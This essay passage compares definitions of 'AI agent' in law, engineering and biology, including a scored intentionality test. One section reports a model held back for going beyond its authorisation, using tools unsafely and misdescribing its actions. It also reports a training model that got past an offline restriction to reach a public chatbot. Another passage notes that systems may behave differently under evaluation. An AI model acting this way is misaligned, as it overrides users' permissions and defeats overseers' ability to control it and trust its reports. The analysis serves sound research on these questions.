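The average of the five scores determines the system's level. An average below 1 is level 0, from 1 up to 2 is level 1, from 2 up to 3 is level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 is level 3, and anything higher is level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer, and estimate its score at about 3.0. They suggest that the lawyer might have to approve the most important clauses at that level.

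Because of the thresholds, a one-point difference on one dimension can change a system's level. A system that scores 3 on every dimension is at level 3, but if one evaluator gives it 2 for foresight, its average falls to 2.8 and it drops to level 2. An average can also hide large differences. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3 with a 0 for foresight also average 3.0, although a determined system that anticipates nothing is dangerous in a different way from one that is moderately good at everything. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend choosing safeguards based on the separate scores. They also call the thresholds provisional and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test or shown that evaluators would agree.

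Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* aims to give developers and regulators a working standard. The test might serve them well but be of limited use to alignment researchers, because it grades how persistently and coherently a system pursues its goals, whatever they are. A system that pursued a harmless goal this way would get a high score.

Official bodies have managed with much less. The voluntary international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This definition might include a thermostat. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" but not an "AI agent". Its definition mentions autonomy and "explicit or implicit objectives", but many of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring, rather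 than on how much of an agent it is.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers need to know whether a system will do only what they and its users have authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Both articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report and give no test results.

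OpenAI does not seem to have needed a definition of "goal" to make this decision. Suppose a user allows a system to edit files in one folder, and it deletes a file in another. Testers can tell from the log that the system exceeded its permission without knowing whether it was trying to help the user or finish sooner. They can also compare a model's reports with the log and reject the model for making false ones. They would have to say something about why the model made a false report only if they wanted to call the report deceptive.

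Mint describes another incident with the same feature. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a restriction that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. We can tell that this was a violation without knowing the model's goal in reaching the chatbot.

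A definition of "agent" would not have helped OpenAI much either. Foster leaves authority out of his definition because it is a relation between a system and the person it works for. If two users gave different permissions to copies of the same system, the copies could behave identically and yet one could stay within scope while the other exceeded it.

However, "scope" is not an exact concept. If a user says "get the website working again by noon", the system has to judge whether this allows it to restart the server or to pay for a new one. People rarely list everything they permit, so someone has to interpret their instructions. This is the difficulty Davidson found in ascribing beliefs and desires, but applied to what the user wants rather than what the system wants.

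OpenAI also had to balance staying within scope against finishing the job. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model that asked permission for every step would never exceed its scope, but few people would want to use it. The right balance depends on how serious a mistake would be.

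The model's goals matter more now that OpenAI has to fix it. Digital Trends says the company plans to investigate the cause. The model might have misunderstood its limits, it might have learned in training that finishing a task matters more than asking, or it might have been pursuing something of its own. Each explanation suggests a different fix and different behavior in untested situations. But investigators may be able to compare such explanations without a general definition of "goal", as METR did when it looked for the motive behind the attack on Hugging Face.

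### Whether biologists need the concept at all

Biologists disagree about whether "agent" is worth having as a scientific term. The philosopher Samir Okasha defends some limited uses of it in a 2023 paper, which *Concepts of agency in biology* summarises for alignment researchers. He finds two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some people want to say what makes a whole organism different from an organ or an ecosystem. Others treat an organism as if it were an agent, even if it isn't one, to understand its evolved behaviour. For example, a biologist might work out how many eggs a bird would lay if it were trying to raise as many chicks as possible, then check whether real birds lay that number.

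Okasha thinks these uses call for different concepts. Biologists can borrow the economist's idea of consistent choice, or the philosopher's idea of acting on beliefs and desires, to treat an organism as if it were an agent. To say what is special about organisms, they would do better with something like the AI researcher's idea of a system that responds flexibly to its surroundings. But the immune system also responds flexibly, so this concept needs a further condition to single out whole organisms.

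DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* that one popular concept of agency has no research programme. According to this concept, every organism can pursue goals and determine its own activity in a way that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Saying that an injured animal has the goal of healing, for example, does not predict when healing will fail or explain why it does. Biologists learn more by tracing the signals that make cells multiply and close the wound, and natural selection explains why those signals work as well as they do.

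DiFrisco and Gawne also object that behaviour fits too many goals. If a stem cell dies before it develops into a particular kind of cell, they ask, was dying its goal? They think that, for most organisms, biologists can test an answer only if it is based on natural selection. They allow that people have goals in the psychological sense, and they don't object to evolutionary biologists who use "agent" openly as a metaphor. Okasha's "as if" use mostly survives this criticism, though they would deny that it reveals anything biologists had neglected.

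The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accepts that such bold claims would need strong evidence, but he complains that DiFrisco and Gawne criticize a broad target. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a moderate position. They argue that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a step-by-step one and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but may also leave things out. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* presented the dispute as still open.

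Biologists need a definition of "agent" less than lawyers or engineers do. They can study how wounds heal or why birds migrate without deciding whether cells or birds are agents, and those who find the word misleading can stop using it. OpenAI could also have avoided the word, but it would still have had to decide whether to release its model.

### Can urgency produce agreement?

Three of these definitions give different results for the same four cases. *Mind Everywhere*, a defence of goal-directed explanation in biology, gives the broadest definition. It counts any system that can promote its own goals as an agent, including cells and social groups.

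| Case | Foster | Common law | *Mind Everywhere* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that restarts servers by a fixed rule | No | No | Unclear |
| AI system that drafts and revises contracts | Yes | No | Probably |
| Bacterium | No | No | Yes |
| Employee who orders supplies for a firm | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these differences are harmless, since Foster is defining a kind of software and has no reason to include people or bacteria. But the contract system matters to both engineers and lawyers. An engineer has good reason to call it an agent because it needs a budget and a memory, while a court has good reason not to because it wants to hold the lawyer or the developer responsible. Neither would gain by adopting the other's definition. Church and Turing never faced a choice like this, because a function that was calculable for one purpose and not for another would have been useless in the proof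 they both wanted.

Urgent needs can force people to agree on a definition anyway. Many countries make it an offence to drive with more than a fixed concentration of alcohol in the blood. People may disagree about what being drunk is, and the same concentration affects some drivers more than others. But police and courts needed a limit that they could measure and apply to everyone, so legislators chose one. The same could happen to "AI agent". Developers, insurers and courts have separate needs, but if a law required a licence for agents, they would all need to know who must have one. They would then have to use the law's definition, whatever they thought of it.

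Alignment researchers might find such a definition disappointing. A developer whose system scored 3.0 on the Functional Intentionality Test could shorten its memory to bring the score down to 2.8 and avoid the stricter rules for level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari want developers to be able to lower a system's score like this, since less persistent systems should be easier to control, but they also warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. A legal threshold gives every company near it a reason to optimise against it, and it is unlikely to be a True Name in Wentworth's sense. Legislators can correct a limit after accidents show that it is too high, but alignment researchers want a definition before the first serious accident, and they want it to work for systems nobody has built yet.

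A rough standard could still help them, as rough thermometers helped scientists, if people used it widely and kept records. If systems with high scores for volition turned out to exceed their permissions more often than others, researchers would learn something about which features matter. If the scores predicted nothing, researchers would drop the test, as psychologists dropped other quantities they had defined exactly.
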